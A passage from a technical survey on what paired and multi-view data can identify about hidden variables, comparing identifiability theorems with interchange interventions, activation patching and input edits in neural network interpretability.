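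If A and B run from 1 to 10, F could still depend on C when their sum is 2 or 20. Only (1, 1) gives a sum of 2 and only (10, 10) gives a sum of 20, so no pair of inputs with either sum can differ in A and B. Allowing pairs that differ only in C rules out this dependence.

Every function of P passes this test, including a constant and a function that records only whether P is even. Of these, only functions that give each of the 19 possible sums its own value have the maximum entropy. If all inputs are equally likely, that maximum is about 4.03 bits, compared with 1 bit for the even-or-odd label. The pairs therefore identify P up to a relabelling of its values. With whole numbers, the relabelling can be any one-to-one code, including one that swaps 6 and 8, so the pairs show which inputs share a value of P but not that P is computed by addition.

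The argument does not depend on P being a sum. Pairs that agree on A + C, such as (4, 2, 8) and (7, 1, 5), single out A + C in the same way, and pairs that agree on B − A, such as (4, 2, 8) and (5, 3, 1), single out B − A. Whoever selects the pairs must first calculate the quantity for every input, so they must already know which quantity they want. Random pairs don't avoid this requirement. Some agree on P and others on A, but only a constant function has the same value for both inputs in every pair, and sorting the pairs requires knowing which quantity to sort by.

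Recovering shared content shows less when the views are a network's activations. Suppose a researcher trains an encoder on a layer's activations, using pairs of inputs that agree on P = A + B, and the encoder recovers P. If the layer holds A and B separately, the encoder could have done the addition itself. The result shows only that the activations determine P, which is true of every layer that preserves A and B, including the input. In an interchange intervention, the source run and the patched run also share content, but the researcher determines what they share by choosing the site to patch.

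Data augmentation depends on selection in the same way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the choice of alteration implicitly determines what counts as content. Their image experiments also show how hard it is to alter only what one intends. They created the Causal3DIdent images, which show seven kinds of object, and made pairs either by altering the image, as researchers do in practice, or by changing chosen hidden variables and rendering the scene again. The table gives a classifier's score for the kind of object and R² for the other two variables.

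| Change between the two images | Kind of object | Spotlight position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion of the image | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| New values for the hidden colours | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Small crop of the image | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| New values for the hidden positions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Small crop and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| New values for hidden positions and colours | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

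The kind of object never changes within a pair, so in theory it is always content. The encoder preserved it whenever the researchers changed the hidden variables directly. When they only cropped the image, the encoder stored the background colour and lost the object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that altering the image adds variation missing from the scene model, which gives the encoder other constant features to use as shortcuts. Combining crops with colour distortion, which also works well on ordinary photographs, removed the shortcuts. Even then, the spotlight's position remained readable, at 0.93, although one might have expected cropping to discard it.

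### What agreement on one factor leaves open

Selecting pairs by a known factor is a form of weak supervision, and Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what it guarantees. Suppose images vary in size, shape and colour, and a model has a learned variable Z that is meant to represent size. Shu and colleagues separate two properties:

- Z is consistent with size if, while Z stays fixed, the object's size stays fixed whatever happens to the other learned variables.
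- Z is restricted to size if changing Z alone changes nothing except the object's size.

Pairs of images that agree on object size guarantee consistency. The analyst trains a generator to produce pairs that share only Z, until their joint distribution matches that of the real pairs. The two objects in a generated pair must then also have the same size. Since the generator's other variables vary freely between the two images, size can't depend on them.

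The same pairs do not guarantee restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues give a counterexample using the kind of rotation that also invalidates a step in Locatello and colleagues' proof. The first factor is a random angle, and the other two are the coordinates of a random point on a disc. A second model draws its own angle and point, then rotates the point by the angle. It produces the same pairs, but changing its angle from 0 to 90 degrees also moves the point (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5).

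In the running example, pairs that agree on P therefore don't determine what it means to change P alone. Starting from (4, 2, 8), one can raise P from 6 to 8 in several ways. Holding A fixed gives (4, 4, 8), holding B fixed gives (6, 2, 8), and holding B − A fixed gives (5, 3, 8). Each choice corresponds to a different description of the remaining variables, and all of these descriptions are consistent with the pairs.

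More pairs can settle it, because consistency for one group of factors is the same property as restrictiveness for all the others. An analyst who also has pairs that agree on everything except size therefore gets both. Shu and colleagues prove rules for combining guarantees, such as the intersection rule, by which consistency for {size, shape} and for {shape, colour} implies consistency for shape. If every factor has its own consistency guarantee, the model separates all of them. The intersection rule requires that one can get from any possible combination of factors to any other by changing one permitted group at a time, through combinations that actually occur. If every large object is red and every small one blue, there is no such path between them.

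Shu and colleagues trained 864 generative models on a data set of simple 3D shapes, each with supervision aimed at one factor. Scores were generally highest for the property and factor that the theory predicted. One of six tests of the intersection rule did not fit this pattern, which the researchers traced to a training setting that stopped the generator from matching the data. When they gave models pairs for every factor, disentanglement was consistently high on five image data sets.

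A less expected result was a strong correlation between consistency and restrictiveness across the 864 models, even though the training targeted only one of them. No theorem explains this correlation, so it must come from the inductive biases of the models and the training method. Shu and colleagues think it has led other researchers to believe that agreement on a factor is enough to isolate it. It is still not known why the correlation is so strong.

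### Splitting a block with noise or with more views

Noise that differs between views can separate the variables inside a block. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, consider independent sources that two instruments record through different unknown mixing functions. At least one instrument receives a corrupted copy of the sources, with separate noise on each source.

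The analyst trains a classifier to tell matched recordings, which come from the same sources, from mismatched ones. The best possible classifier computes log p(x₁, x₂) − log p(x₁)p(x₂). The stretching from the mixing functions cancels in this difference, much as it does in a ratio of densities from two interventions, leaving a sum with one term per source. Each term involves only that source and its noisy copy. If the analyst builds the classifier as a sum of the same form, using an invertible encoder, then under a further condition each coordinate of the encoder depends on a single source. The method recovers the sources up to a relabelling of each one's values if one view is free of noise, but only the noisy copies if both are noisy. With infinitely many views, additive noise and some further conditions, it recovers the sources up to scale and offset.

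The further condition, called sufficiently distinct views, requires the relation between source and noisy copy to vary in enough different ways. For D sources, there must be 2D linearly independent vectors of first and second derivatives of the terms in the sum. Additive normal noise does not meet this condition when there are two or more sources, because the second derivatives are then constant and at most D + 1 of the vectors can be independent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though identification does fail in some cases that violate it. If A and B are independent standard normal variables and the second view adds normal noise of equal variance to each, rotating the sources and their noisy copies together does not change the joint distribution, so the pairs fit A + B and B − A as well as they fit A and B. This failure follows from the definitions. Gresele and colleagues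 report no experiments in their main text.

Views that miss some of the hidden variables can also be used to split a block, even if the sources are not independent. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) let each view depend on its own subset of the hidden variables through its own invertible mixing function. Training an encoder for each view to agree with the others while keeping its entropy high identifies the variables shared by all the views as a block. A single proof covers several earlier results, including those of von Kügelgen and colleagues and Gresele and colleagues.

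In their main example there are six hidden variables and four views:

| View | Hidden variables it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₅ |
| 2 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅, z₆ |
| 3 | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₆ |
| 4 | z₁, z₂, z₄, z₅, z₆ |

Views 1 and 2 share z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₅, and views 1 and 3 share z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄. From these two blocks one can identify their intersection, z₁, z₂ and z₃. All four views share z₁ and z₂, so if z₃ is independent of them, one can remove them from the intersection and obtain z₃ by itself. The same steps isolate z₄, z₅ and z₆ if they are also independent of z₁ and z₂. No combination of these views separates z₁ and z₂ from each other, because both occur in every view.

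Training a new set of encoders for every subset of views would soon become impractical. Yao and colleagues therefore also prove a version of their result that uses one encoder per view and learned switches that select the coordinates of each shared block.

In simulations with independent variables, the learned representations predicted the shared variables with an R² close to 1 and the other variables with an R² close to 0. Yao and colleagues also compared their method with the paired autoencoder of Locatello and colleagues, on pairs of images that differed in a random subset of hidden variables. Their method had a disentanglement score of 0.42 against the autoencoder's 0.11 on one data set, and 0.30 against 0.09 on another. They suspect that it does better because it does not have to reconstruct complicated images. The scores are still low for a setting in which both methods have identifiability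 guarantees. In another experiment, one training run with two images and a caption as views reproduced the results of two earlier studies that had each used two views, though the researchers supplied the true membership of the shared blocks. They name discrete variables and limited data as the main gaps between theory and practice.

If the hidden variables are A, B and C, and each view depends in full on some of them, then any block the views share is also a set of these variables. Two views might share {A, B}, which determines P, but they can't share P alone. For the views to share only P, one of them has to depend on A and B only through their sum. Suppose A and B are a day's gains or losses on two investments, and one record lists both while another shows only the total. If we describe the day by P and B − A instead, the first record depends on both variables and the second only on P.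 The shared content is P, and under the conditions of Yao and colleagues' theorem the two records identify it up to relabelling. Nobody has to select days by their total, because the second record already gives it.

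## The pairs inside an interchange intervention compared with the pairs in the theorems

An interchange intervention uses two inputs but runs the network three times: once on the base, once on the source, and once on the base with activations patched in from the source. Any two of these runs form a pair, and the three pairs differ in what stays the same, what changes, and what the researcher knows about the change. Whether the experiment supplies the data the theorems need therefore depends on which pair we consider.

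Few researchers have linked interchange interventions with paired and multi-view data. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, prove theorems about paired data, and cite Geiger and colleagues' work on neural networks when they explain why a coarser causal model can help with interpretability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues start from interpretability. In *Position* they argue that recovering meaningful variables from activations is a problem in causal representation learning, and they list paired samples among the kinds of data that can solve it. The division into three pairs below and most of the comparison with the theorems are deductions from the definitions.

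### The three pairs

Suppose for now that the site holds only P. In the running example, the patched run then combines the base's inputs, (4, 2, 8), with the source's P = 8 and gives O = 16.

| Pair | Same in both members | Different | What the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run and source run | Only the network's weights | A, B, C, P and O | Both inputs, but not which internal variables differ |
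| Base run and patched run | The input, and everything that does not depend on the site | P and O | The site, but not which variable it holds |
| Source run and patched run | The activations at the site, so P = 8 | A, B, C and O | Where the runs agree, but not which variable they agree on |

The base run and the patched run come closest to a pre- and post-intervention pair. Everything the network computes before the patched site, or along routes that bypass it, is the same in both. In Brehmer and colleagues' theorem, the analyst doesn't know the intervention's target but may assume that it is one of the true variables. By contrast, a researcher who patches a network knows exactly which numbers she replaced but not whether they make up one variable.

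This matters most when the site is a subspace. The researcher then chooses a change of coordinates R and a matrix D that marks the coordinates to swap, and replaces the base's activations with

ĥ = R⁻¹((I − D) R h(b) + D R h(s)).

If R is poorly chosen, the swap moves a mixture of P and something else. *Distributed alignment search*, a widely used method, trains R to make the patched outputs match the high-level model's predictions.

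The source run and the patched run share whatever the site carries. Under the conditions of von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, an encoder trained on a later layer of both runs recovers this shared content as a block, to the extent that the later layer preserves it. If the site is a whole layer and no path bypasses it, the patched run is identical to the source run from that layer on, so both runs output 15 and the two views are identical.

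The correlation between outputs shows how much each pair has in common. If all inputs are equally likely and the network behaves like the high-level model, the base and source outputs have a correlation of 0. The base and patched outputs share only C, which accounts for one third of the variance of O, so their correlation is 1/3. The source and patched outputs share P, so their correlation is 2/3.

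### Pairs of independent inputs

Li and colleagues generate their pairs by the same steps as Brehmer and colleagues, except that one intervention may change several variables at once. When it does, the pairs may identify only a coarser model. They stress that the analyst needs the joint distribution of the two observations. They think such data suit systems observed over time, where a random intervention may occur at any step.

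Researchers who run interchange interventions often draw the base and the source at random, independently of each other. As data for a theorem, such input pairs are worth no more than single inputs:

1. Independence means that p(b, s) = p(b)p(s). The activations h(b) and h(s) are therefore independent too.
2. Take a rival description of the hidden variables that produces the same distribution of single activations as the true one, such as the rotated description of A and B.
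3. If the rival also draws its two members independently, it produces the same product, and so the same joint distribution of pairs.

Independent pairs, however many there are, therefore cannot exclude a rival explanation that unpaired data cannot exclude. For example, the million ordered pairs formed from 1,000 inputs carry the same information about the hidden variables as the 1,000 inputs.

Some of these pairs will look like sparse interventions by chance. When each number runs from 1 to 10, two independent inputs differ in all three numbers 72.9% of the time, in exactly two 24.3% of the time and in exactly one 2.7% of the time. If a researcher keeps only the pairs that differ in one number, the two inputs in each pair depend on each other, but the extra information comes from her selection, which required knowing A, B and C.

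Sources drawn independently of the base input are still useful in the patched run. The base and patched runs share an input, so they are statistically dependent however the researcher chose the source.

### Whether the new value depends on the old state

Brehmer and colleagues assume perfect interventions, in which the target's new value is independent of the state before the intervention. If the researcher draws the source independently of the base, the patched value h(s) is independent of everything in the base run, and the later layers use it whatever the base's inputs were, so the base and patched runs meet this condition exactly.

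This excludes rival variables in the same way as Brehmer and colleagues' proof. For example, a rival hypothesis could be that the site holds D = P − C instead of P. Setting P to 8 makes D equal 0 when the base has C = 8 and 3 when it has C = 5, so D's new value depends on the base.

If the source is a minimal edit of the base, such as the same input with A raised by 1, the patched value of P is always the old value plus 1. D also rises by 1 in every pair, so we cannot use these pairs to distinguish P from D. They are like the fixed shifts in Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, which needs a shift for every variable. Pairs that raise C alone would distinguish P from D, because they leave P unchanged but lower D.

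Minimal edits are common with language models because they change few variables at once. A typical pair of prompts is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ mostly in the landmark. A site that holds the landmark may also hold information about the length or grammar of the sentence, and an independent source could change that information too. However, a minimal edit violates the condition of perfect intervention, which an independent source satisfies.

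### A pair with a known right answer

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, built base and source inputs so that the task determines what the patched run should output. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The site is part of the state after the last input token, and the input can affect the output only through that state.

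To make a pair, they start from a random sequence and choose a random set of positions. The base keeps the original tokens outside the set and gets random tokens inside it. The source does the reverse. In their example the chosen positions are 1 and 3:

| Sequence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | b | d | a | c |
| Base | X | d | Y | c |
| Source | b | 4 | a | 1 |

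If the researchers can find the part of the state that stores each position, moving positions 1 and 3 from the source to the base should make the network write the original sequence, b d a c, which neither input contains.

The base and the source are not closely related statistically, although they look it. At every position, one holds the original random token and the other holds a fresh one. If the replacements come from all 30 tokens, two sequences of the same length are independent, so the argument about independent inputs applies to them. The experiment is informative because it combines the patched run with the known answer.

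The team tested three hypotheses about how the state stores the sequence: a separate subspace for each token, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and a separate scale for each position. Under the third hypothesis, all tokens share the same directions, and a token's position determines the size of its contribution. To test it, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for the position, instead of swapping a subspace. The table shows how often the patched network wrote the whole sequence correctly, averaged over five training runs.

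| Size of the state vector | Subspace per token | Subspace per neighbouring pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Without patching, the two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so their states must contain the tokens. The zeros therefore mean only that the method found no linear subspace that holds one token by itself. To check that the search method was not at fault, Csordás and colleagues also showed that it succeeds on equally small networks that do not read their own output back in as they write.

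Testing the hypothesis about neighbouring tokens requires different input pairs. Changing the third token of b d a c to e changes two pairs of neighbouring tokens, (d, a) and (a, c). The source therefore has to contain d, e and c in positions 2 to 4, matching the base on either side of the changed token. The base and source are not independent, and the researcher had to know which variables she was testing before she could build them.

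### What takes the place of noise

The theorems use pairs that share all the exogenous noise except the target's, and in a network the input corresponds to the noise. The base and patched runs meet this condition exactly because they have the same input, but the base and source runs do not because their whole input differs. The source run supplies the target's new value in the patched run. Edits to the input raise a further problem for the theorems, because internal variables such as P have no noise of their own.

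Language models usually add randomness at the end. The network scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. If the base run and the patched run draw tokens independently, their texts may differ even when the patch has no effect.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats this randomness as exogenous noise. Drawing a token is equivalent to adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. Once these numbers are fixed, the text follows deterministically from the network. Given a text that a model has already written, the method samples noise that could have produced it, then generates the text again with the same noise after an intervention.

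As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, the effects of interventions do not determine the counterfactuals, just as unpaired samples do not determine the distribution of pairs. Suppose a patch raises the probability of token X from 60% to 70%, and the only alternative is Y. One sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and picks X whenever u is below X's probability. Another does the same in the base run, but in the patched run picks X whenever u is above 0.3. Both produce X 60% of the time before the patch and 70% after it. If the base run produced X, then u is below 0.6, and the first sampler always produces X again in the patched run, while the second switches to Y whenever u is below 0.3, which is half of these cases.

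In this two-token example, the Gumbel method gives the same answer as the first sampler because raising the score of X relative to Y cannot change the sampled token from X to Y. But the probabilities alone don't determine which method to use. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel method by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions, and accept that other choices are possible.

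They applied the method to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b after three kinds of intervention: steering the activations, editing a stored fact, and training the model to follow instructions. All had unintended side effects. An intervention on gender, for example, also altered unrelated completions. Because the noise is the same before and after the intervention, such differences can be attributed to the intervention rather than to a new draw of the noise.

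An easier solution for a researcher who runs both members of the pair herself is to record the random numbers and reuse them, or to compare the scores before any draw. She needs to infer the noise only when she has a text but no record of how the software drew it.

### More variables than dimensions

Every theorem on paired data described so far requires an invertible mixing function, meaning that different states of the hidden variables always produce different observations. If the observation is a layer's activations, the layer has to preserve all the variables. If it keeps only P and C, no pairs can recover A and B from it.

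Superposition is a less obvious failure. The superposition hypothesis, which Joshi and colleagues name as a motivation for much current work on interpretability, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three variables by adding up multiples of three unit vectors that point 120 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero, so adding 1 to all three variables leaves the activations unchanged. For example, the states (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activations.

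A restriction on the variables can repair this. If they are never negative and at least one is always zero, every activation vector corresponds to exactly one state. But this rules out many combinations, and the theorems of Ahuja and colleagues and of von Kügelgen and colleagues need (almost) all combinations to be possible. Patching can also break the restriction. Suppose the base state is (0, 1, 1), the source state is (1, 0, 0), and we give the base the source's first variable. The result is (1, 1, 1), which produces the same activations as (0, 0, 0), so the later layers receive what they would receive if no variable were on.

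The small networks of Csordás and colleagues fail differently, because they store tokens at different scales in the same directions. This storage scheme can still be invertible if each scale is distinct enough to read off. It breaks the assumption behind swaps of linear subspaces, but not the theorems' assumption, since the theorems allow nonlinear mixing functions. A researcher could in principle replace R with a nonlinear change of coordinates, and Csordás and colleagues note that existing theory permits any invertible one.

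### Activations that match no input

In the theorems, the same mixing function generates both members of a pair, so each member is a possible observation. The base and source runs always meet this condition, but the patched run may not, because it combines activations from two runs and there may be no input that produces that combination.

In the running example, whether swapping P gives a state that some input produces depends on what else the layer holds. If it holds P and C, swapping P always gives such a state, because all 190 combinations of their values occur for some input. If it holds A, B and P, the swap gives A = 4, B = 2 and P = 8, which no input produces because P is always A + B. When the base and source inputs are independent, the swap gives a possible state only if their sums are equal, which happens for 6.7% of pairs.

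Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this problem is general. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) are both on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of c + (r, 0) with the second coordinate of c + (0, r) gives c + (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √2 r, or about 1.41 r.

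For other shapes, suppose every swap stays within the natural set. We can then build any combination of the values its coordinates take, by starting with a natural vector that has the desired first coordinate and swapping in each remaining coordinate from another natural vector. The set must therefore contain every such combination, and the only convex shapes that do are boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

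Grant and colleagues also measured how far common methods move activations in real models. They tested adding the average difference in activations between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them (a sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features), and running interchange interventions with a version of distributed alignment search. The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured distance as the work needed to move one cloud of points onto another. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than natural activations were from one another.

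The distance alone doesn't show that an experiment is misleading. A change has no effect on the output if, for example, the later layers' weights map it to zero. If the later layers respond only to the sign of a variable, a swap can also combine magnitudes that never occur together without those magnitudes affecting the output.

It can also go wrong. One of their constructed examples is a network that computes

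y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and decides by the sign of y. In every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and have no influence. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the source be (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Swapping in h₂ alone produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision flips to that of the source, so a researcher would conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although it never affects the output on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

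In another example, patching activates a unit that stays silent for every natural input, and this unit alone produces the expected answer. With the same patch, the network gives the expected class in most contexts, but it gives a third class when a context value lies between 0.75 and 1. No natural input in that range would produce that class. A researcher who tested only the other contexts would miss this effect.

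These examples prove that the problem can occur, but they don't show that it is common. Grant and colleagues built them by hand and have no general test for telling a harmful deviation from a harmless one.

They do have a way to reduce the deviations. When distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap, they add a penalty for the distance between the patched activations and the average of natural activations that have the same values of the high-level variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the deviation without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. They also ran a test on simulated activations with ten classes, in which they trained only for the correct output or only for closeness to natural activations:

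| Training objective | Distance from natural activations | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Closeness to natural activations | 0.007 | 99.9% |

A distance more than four times as large thus made almost no difference to accuracy on classes held out of training, so accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem. The distance mattered more when the team learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on a group with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group. But the slope was −0.34, so a difference of 0.025, like the one in the table, corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

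For the theorems, this means that an encoder that works on natural activations need not work on the patched ones.

### Is a patched run a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues hold that patching gives evidence about interventions, not about counterfactuals. They base this view on Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about what one observes, what happens if one intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one level doesn't in general answer questions at the next. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. In one common pattern, a paper described a patching result with a word such as "encodes". The count depends on how one assigns verbs to the levels, and they accept that some of the wording may be only convention.

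A counterfactual keeps the noise of the original case, so the noise has to be inferred if it isn't known. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) and *Computational Identifiability* (2026) both describe the calculation in three steps: abduction (inferring the noise), action (intervening) and prediction (computing the result). Joshi and colleagues illustrate these steps by asking what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have written if layer 5 had had the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, patching performs the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require.

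This is hard to accept when the question is about the activations themselves. The network is a structural model, and the researcher has all of it. The three steps then work out as follows:

1. The only exogenous variable is the input, and the researcher knows that it was b. Abduction therefore puts all the probability on b.
2. Action replaces the computation at the site with the constant h(s).
3. Prediction runs the rest of the network on b, which gives N(b; h ← h(s)).

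If the researcher knows the input and compares scores instead of sampled text, the patched run is by definition the counterfactual for that input. For claims about activations, this answers the open question of when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers, and it holds for any network that the researcher can rerun exactly.

Abduction matters only when part of the record is missing. Suppose a researcher knows that the output was 14 but has lost the input. P might have been 6 with C = 8, or 9 with C = 5. Setting P to 8 would have given 16 in the first case and 13 in the second, and she cannot tell which. A doctor who asks how a patient would have fared on another drug is always in this position, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, whereas a network can be rerun as often as one likes.

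Joshi and colleagues' warning still applies to several uses of patches. Many studies report only the average effect over a set of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 requests, and a patch turns 30 refusals into answers and 30 answers into refusals. The refusal rate stays the same, although the patch changed the result for 60 requests. The researcher has the individual results and can avoid this problem by reporting them. Sampled text needs the same care, because its counterfactual also depends on the sampling noise.

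Claims about high-level variables raise a more serious difficulty. A patched run shows exactly what the output would have been if these activations had been h(s). It shows what the output would have been if P had been 8 only if the site holds P and the swap changes nothing else that later layers use. If the site also holds information about C, the patched run does not isolate the effect of changing P. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that even a true counterfactual for the Eiffel Tower prompt would not show that layer 5 encodes location.

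Joshi and colleagues say that calling a component necessary for an output is also a counterfactual claim, and that it requires a model of what stays fixed. For a given prompt, a researcher can switch the component off, rerun the network and see whether the output changes. But she has to choose what "off" means, since zero, the average activation and the value from another prompt may give different results. Each rerun is an exact counterfactual, but the researcher must still decide which one answers the question about necessity.

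## Input edits as interventions with unknown internal targets

A researcher can also make pairs without patching anything. She runs the network on (4, 2, 8), changes the first number, A, to 5, runs it again, and records a layer's activations both times. She knows she intervened on A, but the variables she cares about are inside the network and change only because the input changed. With a prompt, she may not be able to list those variables. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" may alter what the network computes about the city, the country, the age of the building and the length of the sentence, and the activations aren't labeled to show which of these changed.

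An input and its edited version depend on each other, so the argument that independently drawn pairs add nothing to single runs does not apply to them. They resemble pairs of observations from before and after an intervention whose targets are unknown. Li and colleagues come close to this reading when they list activation patching among the ways to generate the pairs their theorems need. Geiger and colleagues use activation patching to train networks to follow a high-level model. Applying Li and colleagues' theorems to edited inputs is a deduction.

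Unknown targets are a milder problem when the researcher can measure the variables. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) studies this case by fitting neural networks that predict each variable from its causes. The network for a variable can change only in data where an intervention targets that variable. The best-scoring causal graph is then correct up to differences that the interventions cannot reveal, whether or not the researcher knows the targets.

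The ambiguity is worse with hidden variables. According to *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), if the targets are completely unknown, models that fit the data equally well may assign the same intervention to entirely different variables. However, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that for two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough for identifiability, given some further assumptions. The theorem uses unpaired samples grouped by intervention.

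Input edits also never replace an internal mechanism. Brouillard and colleagues give the example of a gene knockout, which shuts a gene off whatever its regulators do, and a knockdown, which weakens the gene but still lets its regulators affect it. Editing A does neither to P, because the network still computes P from A and B exactly as before. The target of an input edit is therefore always a set of input variables.

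### Blocks from the variables that an intervention leaves alone

Brehmer and colleagues need interventions that hit each hidden variable on its own, and an analyst who knows how many variables there are. Li and colleagues drop both requirements. The pairs then identify a coarser causal model, whose variables are blocks of the original ones. Three steps give the blocks:

1. For each target that occurs in the data, list the variables that the intervention cannot affect, which are those neither in the target nor downstream of it.
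2. Put two variables in the same block if every list contains both of them or neither.
3. Draw an arrow from one block to another if some variable in the first directly causes some variable in the second.

Their example has five variables and three targets.

| Target | Variables left unaffected |
|---|---|
| {3} | 1, 2, 5 |
| {3, 4} | 1, 2, 5 |
| {4, 5} | 1, 2 |

Variables 1 and 2 are in every list, variable 5 is in the first two, and variables 3 and 4 are in none. The blocks are therefore {1, 2}, {5} and {3, 4}. Variable 5 gets its own block, even though no intervention targets it alone, because it is the only variable that appears in some lists but not others. Li and colleagues remark that this is perhaps surprising.

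The rule works because an analyst can compare the two members of a pair and detect which part of the hidden state stayed the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use only the part that never changes in any pair. Li and colleagues first sort the pairs by what stayed the same in each, which gives several unchanged parts to compare.

A second theorem sometimes identifies one more variable. The targets {3} and {3, 4} leave the same variables unaffected, so the first theorem does not distinguish them, but variable 3 is the only variable they share. If variable 3 is a single real number, the pairs identify it separately from variable 4. The theorem does not determine how the two are causally related.

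Like Brehmer and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume for both theorems that interventions are perfect, the causal graph is faithful, the mixing function is smooth and invertible, and each variable's noise is continuously distributed.

### The blocks in the running example

In the running example, A and B cause P, and P and C cause the output O. Editing A affects A, P and O, but not B or C. Editing B does not affect A or C, and editing C does not affect A, B or P.

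If the researcher edits each number separately, the lists are {B, C}, {A, C} and {A, B, P}. A is missing only from the first list, B only from the second and C only from the third. P is missing from the first two and O from all three. Each variable has a different pattern, so the rule separates all five. If A and B always change together, there are only two lists, {C} and {A, B, P}. The blocks are then {A, B, P}, {C} and {O}.

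The result depends only on which edits occur:

| Edits that occur | Blocks |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, C alone | {A}, {B}, {C}, {P}, {O} |
| A alone, A and B together, C alone | {A, P}, {B}, {C}, {O} |
| A and B together, C alone | {A, B, P}, {C}, {O} |
| A alone, B alone | {A}, {B}, {C}, {P, O} |
| A, B and C together | one block with everything |

Redrawing the whole input at random corresponds to the last row. In the fourth row, no edit targets C, so P and O always change together and the rule cannot separate them. In the second row, the other theorem would still identify A separately, because A is the only target that leaves exactly B and C unchanged.

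### No input edit moves P while A and B stay fixed

The first row does not settle what the network represents, because the theorem's conditions do not hold in a network and its conclusion fails without them. If the theorem did apply, three kinds of edit, all easy to make, would isolate P without anyone having looked for it. Li and colleagues don't discuss this case, so the following argument is a deduction from their assumptions.

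The theorem assumes that every variable has its own noise, so P could differ between two cases with the same A and B. In the network, P is exactly A + B, so three numbers determine all five variables, which violates this assumption. Faithfulness also fails, because once A and B are fixed, P is constant and therefore independent of O, even though an arrow runs from P to O.

The pairs then give no reason to prefer P to another function of A and B, such as A − B:

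1. The activations h are a function of the input, h = g(A, B, C).
2. When the researcher edits A from a to a′, the pair is g(a, b, c) and g(a′, b, c). Edits to B and C work the same way. The distribution of pairs depends only on g and on how she chooses the inputs and edits.
3. Neither P nor A − B appears in this description. A model that adds P to the list of variables and a model that adds A − B instead both leave g unchanged, so they produce the same pairs.

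Looking at which edits change which quantities doesn't help either. Changing A from 4 to 5 moves P from 6 to 7 and A − B from 2 to 3. Changing B from 2 to 3 also changes both, and changing C changes neither. The same is true of 2A + B. The direction of change doesn't separate P from A − B, even though raising B raises P and lowers A − B, because the theorems recover B only up to a relabelling of its values. If the analyst's version of B is B′ = −B, the difference is A + B′.

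Separating P from its rivals by intervention would require changing P while A and B stay at 4 and 2, and no input does this. Pairs can hold P fixed while A and B change, but they single out P only for someone who has already decided to look for it.

Everything so far assumes that the layer preserves A and B. Suppose instead that it keeps only P and C. Pairs in which only C changes then share P, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem identifies P up to a relabelling, provided its other conditions hold. A − B is no longer a rival, because the layer has discarded it. The researcher can check this without a theorem by running (4, 2, 8) and (3, 3, 8), which agree on P and C, and seeing whether the activations match.

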